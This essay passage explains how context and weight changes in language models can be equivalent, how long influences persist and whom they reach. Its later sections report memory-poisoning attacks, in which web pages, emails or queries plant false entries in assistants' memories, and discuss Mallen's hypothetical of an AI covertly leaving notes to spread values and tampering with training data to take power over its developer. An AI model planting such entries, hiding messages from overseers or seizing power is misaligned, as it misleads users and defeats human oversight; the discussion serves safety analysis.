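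Changing the scale is exact in theory but can be difficult numerically. If an entry of the unscaled output is *h* and the result must rise by *r*, the scale must rise by *r*/*h*, which is very large when *h* is close to zero. Goldwaser and colleagues also prove that the equivalence can fail in a block that normalises its output without a trainable scale, though they know of no real model built that way.

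The experiments covered Gemma 3 models with 1 and 4 billion parameters and Falcon-7B. The proof also applies to Llama, which was not tested. One prompt asked for a Mars weather forecast in the voice of a slightly annoyed robot. The original model received the prompt, while a copy with altered weights had to produce the same forecast without any context.

With 32-bit numbers, the two versions of Gemma chose the same token every time. With a common 16-bit format, they agreed on 87.5% of tokens, and moving most of the correction from the scale into a matrix raised this to 100%. The two versions of Falcon matched in 16 bits without this adjustment.

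To produce the forecast, the researchers computed new weight changes for every token, absorbing the prompt and everything written so far, rather than using a single altered model. When the patched model and the original disagreed on a token, the patched model had to continue with the original's. Goldwaser and colleagues explain that the changes depend on the token and must be recomputed at each step. Keeping one set during free generation fails because newly generated tokens alter the attention layer's output.

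The original model also has to process the full context before anyone can compute the changes, so the method doesn't reduce the computation needed to run a model. It is useful for studying how context affects one.

### Turning prompts into reusable edits

A reusable edit has to work for many inputs. In the example with *W*, suppose the context changes both (1, 0) and (0, 1) to (1, 1). The corrections to the output are then (0, 2) and (1, 0), respectively. A single matrix with rows (0, 1) and (2, 0) gives both corrections exactly.

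A third input, (1, 1), is the sum of the first two, so the matrix has to correct it by the sum of their corrections, (1, 2). But if the context changes the input itself to (1, 2), the right correction is (0, 2). No single edit to the matrix can make all three corrections exactly. For inputs with *d* entries, a matrix can match up to *d* independent inputs exactly, which resembles the limit on how many keys a linear-attention matrix can keep apart.

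Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, choose the compromise by least squares. They run a model on sample inputs with and without an instruction, and record the attention output *a*ᵢ without it and the difference δᵢ that it makes. The edit is the matrix with the smallest total squared error over the samples:

Δ = (*W*δ₁*a*₁ᵀ + … + *W*δₙ*a*ₙᵀ)*Z*⁻¹, where *Z* = *a*₁*a*₁ᵀ + … + *a*ₙ*a*ₙᵀ.

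The first bracket adds up an outer product for each sample, and *Z*⁻¹ corrects for overlap between the samples. The average of the differences serves as a bias. Repeating this for each layer produces an ordinary set of edited weights that works without the instruction.

Mazzawi and colleagues compared the original 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3, which had the instruction or information in its context, to the edited model, which did not.

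| Task | Original model, with context | Edited model, without context |
|---|---|---|
| Add or multiply three single-digit numbers | 100% | 100% |
| Translate a French word into English | 97.4% | 92.7% |
| Translate a Spanish word into English | 98.4% | 95.0% |
| Name a country's capital | 79.0% | 47.6% |
| Look up a value in a new 32-entry dictionary | 100% | 91% |

The translation scores measure similarity of meaning rather than exact matches. In another test, the model had to rewrite toxic sentences politely. The edit reduced measured toxicity from 90.5% to 6.2%, slightly more than the written instruction did, but the rewritten sentences were less similar to the reference versions.

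Mazzawi and colleagues describe the performance as comparable to prompting with the full context. This is true for arithmetic and roughly true for translation, but not for capitals. The edits probably work best when the instruction only has to select something the model can already do, such as adding numbers. This isn't the whole explanation, because the edits did poorly on capitals, which the model often knows.

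In the dictionary test, which involved new information, accuracy depended on how the questions were worded. When they were phrased differently from those used to compute the edit, accuracy fell from 91% to 42.7% with 32 entries and from 100% to 83.3% with four. Mazzawi and colleagues attribute the problem to overfitting. An edit made from the false claim about `hmac.new()` might similarly lead an assistant to avoid the function only when a request resembles the samples.

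*Prompt Compression via Activation Aggregation* (2026) describes a more drastic conversion, which compresses a prompt into one vector. The vector is a weighted sum of the model's internal activations for the prompt's tokens, with large weights for keywords and names and small weights for words such as "the". This vector probably preserves the prompt's subject better than its exact wording.

### Test-time training as linear attention

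The equivalence also works in the other direction. It applies to a type of test-time training in which each layer contains a small network of fast weights. For each token, the layer takes a gradient step to train the network to return the token's value when given its key. It then passes the query through the updated network. If the network is a single matrix and the error is a squared distance, this update is the delta rule.

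Recent designs use multi-layer networks and more elaborate optimisers, which are meant to memorise keys and values more accurately. Liu, Elflein and colleagues show in *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention* (2026) that many of these designs still have the form of linear attention.

Their argument depends on the network's last layer, which must be a matrix *M* without a bias. If φ(*x*) is what the earlier layers compute from an input *x*, the network's output is *M*φ(*x*). A gradient step for a key *k* adds an outer product *g*φ(*k*)ᵀ to *M*, where *g* is the learning rate times the direction that reduces the error. After *t* tokens, the matrix is

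*M*ₜ = *M*₀ + *g*₁φ₁(*k*₁)ᵀ + … + *g*ₜφₜ(*k*ₜ)ᵀ.

This is the sum from linear attention plus a starting matrix *M*₀, with *g*ᵢ as the values and φᵢ(*k*ᵢ) as the keys. Momentum, an optimisation method that carries part of each step into later ones, changes only the effective values.

The subscripts on φ matter because, if training also updates the earlier layers, each key goes through a slightly different feature map that depends on all the text before it. The result has the form of linear attention, but a single fixed φ can't produce it from the original keys and values. Reducing it to standard linear attention requires freezing the earlier layers and removing several other components.

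Liu and colleagues began with evidence against the idea that these layers work by memorising. When they took more gradient steps per token, the network fitted its keys and values better, but the whole model performed worse. They also found that queries and keys had very different distributions, so the network received queries unlike the keys it had just trained on.

They then tried two stranger changes: reversing the gradient step so that it increased the error, and giving the network the key again in place of the query. The tests covered a language model, a model that generates new views of a scene, and an image classifier.

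| Version | Language model, perplexity (lower is better) | New views, image quality in decibels (higher is better) | Image classifier, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.43 | 25.94 | 79.34% |
| Gradient step reversed | 16.19 | 25.85 | 79.61% |
| Key in place of query | 16.18 | 25.95 | 79.18% |

None of the scores changed much. The linear attention form explains the results with the reversed step. Reversing the step changes the sign of *g*, and the slow weights could learn to compensate because Liu and colleagues retrained each model from scratch. Using the key as the query doesn't make their feature vectors identical, because φ changes between writing and reading. Extra gradient steps hurt because they make the feature map and values differ from those the model had during training.

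The reversed step is weaker evidence against memorisation than it first appears, because a layer that stores every value with the opposite sign still carries information from earlier tokens to later ones if the surrounding weights flip the sign back. The experiments do undermine the belief that a layer works better the more accurately it fits its keys and values.

Liu and colleagues also simplified the language model step by step until it used standard linear attention. Updating only the last layer of the small network improved perplexity from 16.43 to 15.93. The fully simplified version had a perplexity of 16.80, slightly worse than the original's 16.43, so the elaborate training procedure contributed little. Its layer processed about 125 million tokens per second, compared with 4.3 million for the original.

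The theorem doesn't cover test-time training designs that optimise the model's final prediction error instead of matching keys to values, or those that use a network whose last layer is not a plain matrix. The experiments covered two designs, LaCT and ViTTT. Liu and colleagues expect the result to hold for others, such as Titans, but have not tested them.

### In-context learning as gradient descent

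An older idea is that a standard transformer also trains itself on the examples in its prompt. Von Oswald and colleagues made this idea precise with a construction for linear attention, which Dherin and colleagues reconstruct using specific weights.

Suppose a prompt contains two examples, *x* = 1 with the answer 2 and *x* = 2 with the answer 4, and asks for the answer to *x* = 3. A model that predicts ω*x*, starting from ω = 0, has errors of −2 and −4. One step of gradient descent on half the sum of the squared errors, with a learning rate of 0.1, raises ω by 0.1 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 1. The new prediction for *x* = 3 is 3, halfway to the correct answer of 6.

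Linear attention can get the same number without changing ω. If each example's key is −0.1 times its *x* and the query is 3, the scores are −0.3 and −0.6. If the following layer converts each example into its error, the output is (−0.3)(−2) + (−0.6)(−4) = 3.

The construction shows that a transformer could carry out gradient descent in one pass. It requires attention without the softmax, a prompt of paired inputs and answers, and particular weights. According to Dherin and colleagues, later proofs that training produces such behaviour also used simplified transformers and tasks such as linear regression.

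The paper's experiments tested the idea with softmax attention by comparing the implicit weight changes from a prompt with the changes from actual fine-tuning on the same examples. The two sets of changes reduced the error at similar rates and pointed in similar directions. But the model was again trained on linear regression, so the results are limited evidence about a general language model that reads ordinary text.

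The evidence from language tasks is mixed. Min and colleagues found in 2022 that replacing the answers in a prompt's examples with random ones did not greatly reduce performance. Performance should have fallen further if the model was learning from those answers by gradient descent. The examples may instead help a model recognise a task that it learned during training. Wei and colleagues later found that larger models begin to learn from switched answers. Whether context can teach everything that training can is a separate question that experiments must answer.

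Dherin and colleagues also show that a mathematical resemblance to gradient descent proves little, because any series of weight changes, even a random one, can be written as gradient descent on some loss. If a matrix *W* changes by *G* at some step, one can define the loss as minus the sum of the products of the corresponding entries of *G* and *W*. A gradient step on this loss with a learning rate of 1 adds exactly *G*. It matters more whether the loss measures success at the task in the prompt, which they can prove only in the linear case. Goldwaser and colleagues also warn that rewriting context as a weight change doesn't show that a transformer runs the corresponding learning algorithm.

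### Same output, same function, same lifetime

Context can be equivalent to a weight change in the sense that both produce the same output on a given token. Dherin, Goldwaser and their colleagues proved this for softmax transformers. The result is exact, but knowing the weight change for one token isn't enough to predict how the model will respond to the next question.

A stronger claim is that both compute the same function on all inputs. In a linear-attention layer, *S* gives the same output as the list of tokens for every query. A model with only such layers could discard the text, keep the matrices and continue exactly as before. The edits from Mazzawi and colleagues are meant to produce the same function but only approximate it, and the reworded dictionary questions show how large the error can be.

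Two influences can be equivalent in either sense and still last for different lengths of time. Each weight change in Goldwaser and colleagues' experiments was used for one token, *S* normally lasts for one sequence, and an edited weight matrix lasts until someone replaces it. The software around the model sets these durations. Prefix caching, for example, keeps *S* for later requests, and an engineer could discard an edited matrix after one answer without changing the equations.

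## How long an influence lasts

A provider can use the same matrix for one answer or keep it for years. The proposal to classify influences by persistence and reach builds on this fact in three steps:

1. Context and weights can implement the same change in a model's behaviour.
2. Knowing that an influence is in context or in weights is therefore not enough to know how dangerous it is.
3. Safety work should therefore track how long an influence lasts and whose sessions it can change.

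### What follows from the equivalence

The equivalence establishes step 2. Suppose a linear-attention layer has processed the false claim about `hmac.new()` and added it to its matrix *S*. An engineer could save *S* and install it as a fixed part of the model. The layer would still return the same output for every query, so the claim would do the same damage in each answer, although an auditor would now list it under weights instead of context. One such case refutes the view that the label determines the risk. The label can still provide a reasonable first guess at the risk, because in today's assistants an influence in the weights usually lasts longer and reaches more people than one in a chat.

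Step 3 doesn't follow in the same way. The equations for *S* contain no term for days or users, and rejecting one criterion doesn't establish another. Persistence and reach matter because they determine how many uses an influence affects, and the total harm is that number multiplied by the average harm per use. A false claim in one chat might affect two answers. If the claim is in shared weights, and 10,000 people ask about the function once a month for half a year, it affects up to 60,000 answers.

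Persistence and reach don't determine the average harm per use, which can vary even more. A wrong answer about a library function may waste a few minutes of a programmer's time, while one malicious instruction could lead an agent to delete a company's database. The medium might also matter, if the same material acts differently in weights than in context or is harder to find in weights. Step 3 therefore needs evidence that persistence and reach can be measured and that they predict harm better than the label does.

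### Comparing runs with and without the influence

To measure a persistence horizon, an evaluator runs the system with and without the influence, gives both runs the same later input, and compares their behaviour. Let *D*(*t*) be the difference after *t* tokens, sessions or days. The horizon is the last *t* at which *D*(*t*) reaches a stated threshold. The first drop below the threshold may not mark the end of the influence, which can lie dormant and take effect later. For example, a note about `hmac.new()` may make no difference during a month of web design, then change the answer when someone asks for message authentication.

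A horizon means little unless the evaluator states the threshold, as results from Dennis and colleagues show. Their model's accuracy on questions about a conversation was 78.3 percentage points higher with the full text in context than with no context. The difference fell to 31.4 points after one compaction, in which a summary replaced the text and new work followed, and to 25.0 points after three. The horizon is therefore one or two compactions with a threshold of 30 points, and at least three with a threshold of 20 points.

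Evaluators also have to rule out other causes of a difference. Models usually choose words partly at random, so a single pair of runs proves little. Deleting a sentence also moves all the later text to an earlier position, which can itself change the model's output. *Byte-Exact KV-State Grafting Turns a Frozen Small Model into a Verified-Knowledge Flywheel* (2026) reports that a model gave exactly the same probabilities when it processed a text twice in the same position under deterministic settings. When the text started 128 positions later, the probabilities differed slightly, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of about 0.014, where zero means the distributions are identical. For the run without the influence, replacing the sentence with a neutral one of the same length is therefore safer than deleting it.

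The result also depends on the questions. A difference in the answers shows that the influence still acts, but the influence may persist even when these questions reveal no difference, so a measured horizon is a minimum.

*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "persistence horizon" differently, to mean how long a system retains a changed state. This storage time can be longer or shorter than the effect on behaviour. A note may remain in a memory file for a year without the software ever retrieving it. Conversely, if an assistant copies a claim from a chat into a note, the claim can affect answers long after the user has deleted the chat.

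### Testing memory by behaviour

Information stored in the weights may also fail to affect a model's behaviour. Researchers who work on test-time training often judge an update by how much better the model predicts nearby text. *Beyond Perplexity* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is weak evidence that an assistant will remember what a user told it. The paper proposes giving the system a fact once, removing the text, and then asking for the fact directly, with different wording, and after a delay. The evaluator also checks whether unrelated behaviour has changed and what happens when later information contradicts the fact. For comparison, other versions of the system receive no update, have the fact in their context, or retrieve it from an external memory.

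Few studies have met this standard. Song and colleagues examined 24 papers, six of which were benchmarks for assistant memory. They rated none of the other 18 as direct evidence of lasting memory in a deployed assistant. One author did all the rating, and many of these papers did not claim to produce such memory.

Their own experiment used made-up access codes and three Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. A single training step on a sentence containing a code changed a LoRA adapter, a small correction added to the original weights. All three models then assigned a higher probability to the correct code, even when the question used different words. But none of them produced the code in response to direct, reworded or delayed questions.

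The update had stored something, but its horizon was zero if the threshold is that the model answers correctly. A lower threshold might give a different result. Song and colleagues had the models always choose the most probable token, which hides any shift too small to change the first choice. Under ordinary random sampling, such a shift could occasionally change an answer, which could add up to many changed answers across a provider's millions of users.

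A stronger update to the smallest model raised recall to 72.9% for direct and delayed questions and 54.2% for reworded ones, but the model's pass rate on checks of unrelated behaviour fell from 97.9% to 9.7%. An evaluator who asked only for the code would have concluded that the model remembered it fairly well and missed most of the update's effects. Any measurement of an item's persistence should therefore include questions unrelated to that item.

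Recall was the same immediately and after the delay, so the experiment doesn't show when the influence ends. To find out, an evaluator would have to repeat the questions after longer and longer delays.

External memory had a similar gap between storing information and using it. When a simple keyword search supplied the right sentence, the 1.7-billion-parameter model answered all 48 questions correctly. In a harder test with paraphrases and decoys, the search never ranked the right entry first in 48 attempts. It also failed in all 24 cases in which the store held both an outdated and a current code.

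### The half-life of a fading matrix

For a linear-attention layer that gradually fades old content, one can calculate how quickly the stored trace shrinks. In the simplest case, the layer multiplies its matrix by a factor γ, slightly below 1, before each new token adds its outer product:

*S*ₜ = γ*S*ₜ₋₁ + *v*ₜ*k*ₜᵀ.

After *n* more tokens, a token's contribution has shrunk to γⁿ of its original size. Setting γⁿ equal to ½ and taking logarithms gives the half-life:

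*n* = ln(½) / ln γ.

If a model multiplies its state by a constant factor γ at each token, an illustrative γ of 0.99 halves a token's contribution after about 69 tokens and reduces it to one percent after about 458. For γ = 0.999, these figures are about 693 and 4,603 tokens. Gated DeltaNet, which the recent Qwen models use, computes a new factor for each token, so the remaining share is the product of all the factors since the token was written. Where the factors stay very close to 1, a trace can last for a whole document, though the delta rule may remove it sooner by writing a new value under the same key.

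The half-life limits how much one layer retains from one token, provided that the layer's later inputs stay the same, but in a working model they usually don't. Suppose the assistant repeats the false claim about `hmac.new()` in its own replies every 200 tokens. With γ = 0.99, the half-life is 69 tokens, and each contribution shrinks to 13% of its size before the next one arrives. If every repetition produces the same key and value, the total settles into a cycle between about 15% and 115% of a single contribution instead of fading away.

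A claim can also keep its influence without being repeated, because the keys and values of later tokens can carry traces of it into the matrix. In a hybrid model, the softmax layers also keep the original entry in their KV cache at full strength. The size of a trace doesn't reliably predict its effect. If two words are almost equally probable, 1% of the original contribution may decide between them, but even 50% may change nothing if one word is much more probable.

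Some fast weights have no fixed half-life at all. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, built a model that continues to train on its context while in use. Its attention layers look back over a window of about 8,000 tokens. After every 1,000 tokens or so, the model takes a gradient step to predict that text better, changing feed-forward weights in the last quarter of its blocks. The steps simply add up:

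*W*ᵢ = *W*ᵢ₋₁ − η*G*ᵢ,

where *G*ᵢ is the average gradient for the latest batch of text and η is the learning rate. Since no factor shrinks the earlier steps, each one remains in the sum, though later steps may cancel its effect. Text can therefore still affect the model after it has left the attention window. The model also trains on its own output whenever it has generated enough to fill a batch, so a mistake in its reply can enter the weights that produce the rest of the reply.

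Agents extend this loop beyond the model. Manheim points out in *Context on Context* that they summarise their own context, leave notes for themselves and other agents, and edit files they may read again. He calls the environment "a latent future context window". If an agent writes the false claim into a project's instructions, the next session starts with a fresh copy, however much the claim had decayed in the first session's matrices. Correcting the file may not end the influence immediately, because another agent that has already loaded the old text still has it in context.

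### What ends each kind of store

The events that remove stored data often differ from those that end its effect. The table lists the usual events for each store but gives no durations, because these depend on the provider's settings.

| Store | What removes the data | What can end the effect earlier |
|---|---|---|
| KV cache | The software discards it after the request or session | The relevant tokens fall outside the attention window, or later text corrects them |
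| Fast weights | The software resets them for a new sequence | They fade, or new input overwrites them |
| Context summary | A new summary replaces it, or the session ends | The model overlooks the item among newer text |
| Saved KV state | Someone deletes the file | The provider changes the model, so the saved keys and values no longer fit |
| External memory | A person or program deletes or rewrites the entry | The search stops selecting it |
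| Per-user adapter | The provider deletes or replaces it | The software stops loading it, or the context overrides it |
| Shared slow weights | The provider retires that version of the model | Further training or an instruction in context overrides it |

How long a KV cache lasts depends on whether the software saves it. *Byte-Exact KV-State Grafting Turns a Frozen Small Model into a Verified-Knowledge Flywheel* describes a system that writes keys and values to disk and later loads them into a new session or onto another server. The model's weights never change. In the tests, the loaded state gave exactly the same output as processing the text again, as long as it kept its original position and the hardware and settings matched.

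A 12-billion-parameter Gemma model raised its score on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition from 80.0% to 93.3% using a library of verified solutions saved in this way. Some of the saved solutions were for problems in the test, so the increase doesn't mean that the model became that much better at mathematics. The software is proprietary, so others can't reproduce the generation. Several widely used systems already save KV caches and share them between servers, though often without guaranteeing exact results.

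Other designs reverse the usual lifetimes of context and weights. Niu and colleagues describe MEMO, a method that adjusts all of a model's parameters for a single input. It creates several altered versions of the input and trains the model to make a confident, consistent prediction across them. The software then commonly restores the original parameters before the next input. An auditor who treated every change to the weights as lasting would count a new model for each input, even though none of the changes lasted.

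Text can influence a model for much longer. For example, an instruction in a memory file can affect the model's output for months while the weights stay frozen. MemoryBank, another system in the survey, keeps a searchable history of a user's interactions across sessions. It gradually discards entries based on their age and how often it has retrieved them.

Li, Zhou and Xu (2026), in *Latent Context Compilation*, combine short-lived parameters with long-lived context. They train a temporary LoRA adapter on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters to compress a long text into a small number of artificial tokens. During training, the adapter is active while the model reads the text and inactive while it answers. The model can't access the original text when answering, so any information it needs from the text must come through the artificial tokens. The training objectives are to reconstruct the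 text and to answer unrelated questions as the original model would.

Afterwards, the software computes the KV cache for the artificial tokens and discards the adapter. The cache is about a sixteenth of the original length in the main experiments. It carries the adapter's effect, and the unmodified model can use it for any number of later questions.

### Where one survey draws the boundary of learning

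Niu and colleagues also separate how long a change lasts from where it is stored. They call persistence episodic if the system resets the changed state after an input, document or task, and continual if it carries the state forward. Either can apply to prompts, fast weights, adapters or external memory. A separate measure, the supervision horizon, describes how much evidence goes into each update. For example, a layer may learn from one token at a time and keep the result for the whole sequence.

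Before applying these categories, they have to decide what counts as learning. They exclude ordinary KV caches and hidden states because these change as part of normal inference. They include test-time training layers, which they classify as episodic learning because the layers keep their fast weights for only one sequence.

The matrix in linear attention is a hidden state that can also be treated as trained weights. A test-time training layer with a single matrix carries out the delta rule, and Tandon and colleagues describe two more correspondences. If the layer computes each gradient from the starting matrix instead of the current one, it carries out additive linear attention. If a kernel estimator, which stores every example and averages them by similarity, replaces the network, the result is softmax attention, and the stored examples are the KV cache. The same arithmetic can therefore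 be described as learning or as ordinary inference.

The boundary between test-time training and hidden states is useful for sorting research papers, but it doesn't mark a consistent difference in mechanism. Niu and colleagues require feedback for learning, but this requirement only separates the delta rule from the additive rule. The delta rule uses a kind of feedback, because it corrects what the matrix currently returns, and the additive rule does not. Qwen's and Kimi's recent models, which use forms of the delta rule, would then be learning whenever they read a prompt. The survey's formal definition also covers changes that involve no correction, such as adding an entry to a memory.

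The distinction between episodic and continual persistence is much less affected by the equivalence, because it depends on when the software resets the state. An evaluator can check when that happens without deciding whether the state is a hidden state or a weight matrix. But the reset shows only how long that state lasts. If the assistant writes a note before the reset, the influence continues through the note.

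Niu and colleagues also exclude improvements that become available only through a separate, offline process, such as fine-tuning on saved conversations. This makes sense in a survey of what systems do while in use, but a safety classification has to include such changes, because fine-tuning is one of the ways a remark in a chat can influence a model for longest.

The survey also gives a reason to consider the medium that stores an influence. Parameters that a system keeps updating may drift until its predictions collapse, while an external memory may become outdated, contaminated or too large. Two influences with the same horizon can therefore need different safeguards. Persistence can still be used in safety work, but this difference undermines a version of step 3 in which persistence and reach replace every other property.

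### From a chat to training data

An influence can outlast the store that holds it if something copies it into another store first. Dennis and colleagues propose that an assistant use its context during the day and train a personal adapter overnight. The next morning, it would start with an empty context but with the previous day's lessons in its weights. The false claim about `hmac.new()` could persist in this way.

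The conversations in the experiment were 50,000 to 65,000 tokens long. While the whole text is in context, the model can use the claim directly. About 60,000 tokens of new work follow each compaction. After three rounds of compaction, how well an item survived depended partly on its type. The `hmac.new()` claim is one of the corrections.

| Kind of item | No context | After three compactions | Adapter, no context | Full conversation |
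|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's preferences (184 questions) | 31.8% | 62.0% | 94.3% | 91.1% |
| Corrections (154 questions) | 9.1% | 36.3% | 74.6% | 93.0% |
| Project facts (808 questions) | 7.7% | 31.5% | 78.2% | 89.3% |

Preferences seem to survive compaction far better than corrections or project facts largely because the model often guessed them correctly without any context. Compared with having no context, the compacted conversation added 30 percentage points for preferences, 27 for corrections and 24 for project facts.

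One compaction reduced the conversation's effect from 78.3 points to 31.4, or 40% of its original size. If the loss had followed a constant half-life, only about 5 points would have remained after three compactions, but 25 did. Items that survive one summary are probably the kind that later summaries also keep. A wrong answer could mean that the summary omitted the item or that the model overlooked it among the new work. Dennis and colleagues measured the answers, which don't distinguish between these causes.

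Claude Sonnet 4 reads the full transcripts three times and extracts lessons from them, so the false claim can reach the adapter's weights even if every summary has omitted it. At this stage, the claim is a short written lesson that `hmac.new()` does not exist and that `hmac.digest()` should be used instead.

The system then turns the lessons into short training exchanges. Because the three readings often phrase the same lesson differently, a single idea appears in roughly 40 to 60 exchanges, and each original conversation produces about 18,000. For corrections, the assistant in these exchanges is meant to demonstrate the supposedly right method without making the error first. In the example Dennis and colleagues print, a user asks for an authentication code and the assistant writes it with `hmac.digest()`, without mentioning `hmac.new()`. The false statement has become a demonstration of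 avoiding the function, so someone who searched the training data for the original claim would not find it.

Training goes through these exchanges eight times, which takes about an hour and a half on a data-centre graphics processor and about eight hours on a consumer one. Dennis and colleagues estimate that the whole process costs around $5 per user per night on rented hardware. After training, the model can avoid the function with nothing in its context, so the claim no longer depends on the software keeping some text.

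As the conversations accumulated, the adapter's accuracy on questions about the original conversation stayed between 80% and 82%. This does not show that weights hold information more durably than text, because Dennis and colleagues trained a fresh adapter at each stage, so none had to retain anything through later training. The lessons lasted because the pipeline extracted them from the saved transcripts of all the conversations so far and trained on them again each time.

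## Who can write an influence and whom it affects

If an assistant retrained a personal adapter every night, as Dennis and colleagues propose, the false claim about `hmac.new()` could last for months, but it would mislead only the user whose conversations produced it. The same claim could mislead anyone who asked about the function if it were stored in weights that all customers share. A persistence horizon doesn't distinguish these cases, so the rival classification also needs to include reach, meaning the set of users, sessions and model copies whose behaviour a stored influence can change.

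Write access is the ability of a person, program or model to create or alter an influence. The owner of a memory is often not its main writer. In the comments under Herd's essay, Raphael Roche noted that people can edit, clear or switch off ChatGPT's memory file, but that the model makes most of the entries. Anyone whose text the model reads may therefore be able to affect what it writes there. Because a list of the people with permission to open the file would miss these writers, an evaluator has to trace text back through every program that copies it.

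### Counting exposed sessions

Ranking influences by duration alone can be misleading, because a short-lived influence can affect more sessions than a long-lived one. Suppose a note stays in one user's memory for 180 days, and the user starts 10 sessions a day, each of which loads the note. The note affects 10 × 180 = 1,800 sessions. Now suppose a provider keeps some shared state, such as the saved matrices for an assistant's standing instructions, for only an hour, but 50,000 sessions start from it in that time.

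The shared state affects almost 28 times as many sessions as the note, even though the note lasts 4,320 times as long. If those sessions start at a steady rate, the shared state affects more sessions in just over two minutes than the note does in half a year.

This count doesn't measure severity. For the note to do more harm than the shared state, its average harm per session must be about 28 times larger. That could easily happen if the note gives a company's payment assistant the wrong bank account. The count also gives equal weight to sessions of different sizes, such as an agent's three-day task and a question about the weather.

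The count also assumes that the influence stays in one store. Suppose instead that each memory containing it copies it to an average of *R* others. Starting from one memory, the expected total is 1 + *R* + *R*² + …, which equals 1/(1 − *R*) if *R* is below 1. That gives 2 memories for *R* = 0.5 and 10 for *R* = 0.9. If *R* is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and the influence can keep spreading until it has reached every memory it can, since deleting the original does not remove the copies.

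### Strangers' text in private memories

Over 60 days, Microsoft's security researchers found at least 50 different prompts, from 31 organisations in 14 industries, that tried to write to AI assistants' memories, according to Help Net Security's *That “summarize with AI” button might be manipulating you* (2026). The prompts told an assistant to remember a company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. The Decoder's *Some "Summarize with AI" buttons are secretly injecting ads* reports that most came from ordinary businesses with professional websites, including a security provider, and that the prompts targeted Copilot, ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Grok. In Microsoft's demonstration, an assistant stored a fictitious website as the user's preferred source of productivity advice.

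Such an entry can affect the user's later conversations, even on unrelated subjects, until someone deletes it. Users can view and remove entries in the assistant's settings, but first they have to suspect a problem. Microsoft counted only attempts, and the success rate varied between assistants and changed as providers strengthened their defences, so nobody can calculate the number of exposed sessions from these figures.

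Each memory entry reaches only one user, but a single company can write to many users' memories. If 1,000 visitors to a website end up with the same entry, and each keeps it for 180 days and starts 10 sessions a day, the company reaches 1.8 million sessions.

TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes MINJA, an attack presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. The attacker is an ordinary user who submits queries and has no direct access to the agent's memory. Across GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B, the attacker inserted false records more than 95% of the time, and the full attack succeeded more than 70% of the time. All three models are now old, and a January 2026 paper on agents for health records pointed out that the MINJA experiments used idealised conditions.

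An attacker who can only submit queries contaminates only their own memory if the provider gives each user a separate one. If an agent keeps one memory for everybody, any user can affect all the others.

Email attacks give far more people write access, because a sender needs no account with the assistant's provider. In July 2026, the Russian security news site SecurityLab reported on a study called MEMGHOST, in which even a model trained to ignore outside instructions saved false data to its memory in 49% of cases.

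These percentages measure whether false information entered memory or later had its intended effect, not how long it stayed. The security company Forcepoint illustrates a longer delay with a scenario in which an assistant reads hidden text on a travel page and recommends a bogus booking service a month later. Forcepoint proposes that software store the source of each memory and whether the user has confirmed it, which would at least show who had write access. It also proposes holding back entries that contradict existing ones.

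None of these attacks changes the model's weights. O'Flaherty (2026) reported in November, in *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, that researchers were warning of the danger. Of the figures above, only Microsoft's come from attempts outside research, and the companies behind those attempts wanted free advertising.

### Models that write to later instances

A model could also write to memory for reasons of its own. Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* (Alex Mallen, 2025) examines this possibility. Mallen distinguishes working memory from long-term memory by how long information lasts and how many instances (running copies of a model) share it. Working memory serves a single task, so it is relatively short-lived and shared by relatively few instances. Long-term memory persists across many tasks, perhaps for as long as the model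 is in use. It can be a bank of text or vectors, but a codebase or a company's chat workspace can serve the same purpose.

Herd's definition of memory depends only on whether learning outlasts a session, while Mallen's distinction also depends on how widely it is shared. But the state that 50,000 sessions share for an hour is as brief as working memory and as widely shared as long-term memory, so it doesn't fit clearly into either of Mallen's categories.

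Mallen also counts some regular retraining as long-term memory, such as training a model on recent conversations so that it can recall them. He excludes ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback, because people decide how strongly to reinforce each behaviour and the model has no obvious way to pass on a particular message. Write access can therefore vary in precision. Someone who edits a memory file chooses the exact sentence, whereas a programmer who rejects a suggestion from Cursor's Composer only slightly changes the weights.

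Mallen's main argument concerns values that an instance develops during use. Most unusual values give an instance no reason to care what later instances want, but a value about the long-term future does, because later instances that share it can help to achieve it. An instance with such a value may therefore write notes that pass it on. If other instances read those notes and adopt the value, it can become common even though it was rare at first. In terms of the earlier sum, such a value tends to raise its own *R*. He adds that many long-term, influence-seeking values are dangerous.

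In his example, an AI sometimes notices that it dislikes how its developer treats AI systems. It usually responds in some trivial way, but occasionally it leaves a note in a memory bank that humans can't read, urging later instances to improve AI welfare. After many notes, the concern could become strong enough to motivate an attempt to take power over the developer, for instance by secretly tampering with the training data of future models. An audit before release might find nothing, because the value would spread only during use.

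The argument has several steps that could fail. An instance must develop such a value, have write access to a memory that others use, and write something that its readers adopt instead of ignoring or reporting. Notes also spread because they are useful, such as one about where a project keeps its files, and retrieval software selects notes by their relevance to the task. A note about values has to compete with these, so a motive to spread it doesn't guarantee that it will spread. One of Mallen's proposed countermeasures, splitting memory into several independent banks, reduces how widely an entry spreads but not how long it lasts.

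Mallen called the risk "currently speculative". He knew of no clear example and couldn't say whether the values would spread through a memory bank, shared context or training.

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, the third post in a 2026 series on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes indirect spread, which depends on humans, from direct spread between instances. Adele Lopez has documented indirect spread in which some chatbots adopt a "spiral persona" and persuade users to call it up in other chats, share prompts that produce it and post descriptions of it online.

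An influence can spread directly between instances only through a store they share. An early example is the instruction file that Claude Code's subagents share while working on the same task. The post predicts that agents which learn on the job will share memory banks or even weight updates, because passing on everything through conversation would be inefficient. Until recently, an agent that reconsidered its goals during a chat lost its conclusions when the chat ended. With a shared memory, other instances could read those conclusions and start from them.

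The post also offers some evidence for Mallen's argument. In the documented cases where models tried to influence other models' training data, they were playing a persona that valued self-preservation or self-replication. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because a persona with no interest in spreading would rarely try to, and so would rarely appear among these cases.

If text files define an agent's personality and contain everything it has learned, the agent can copy them and start new agents that read them, without having to steal any weights. This is a disadvantage of text compared with weights, but the post treats opaque memory banks as the greater worry, partly because people can read text files.

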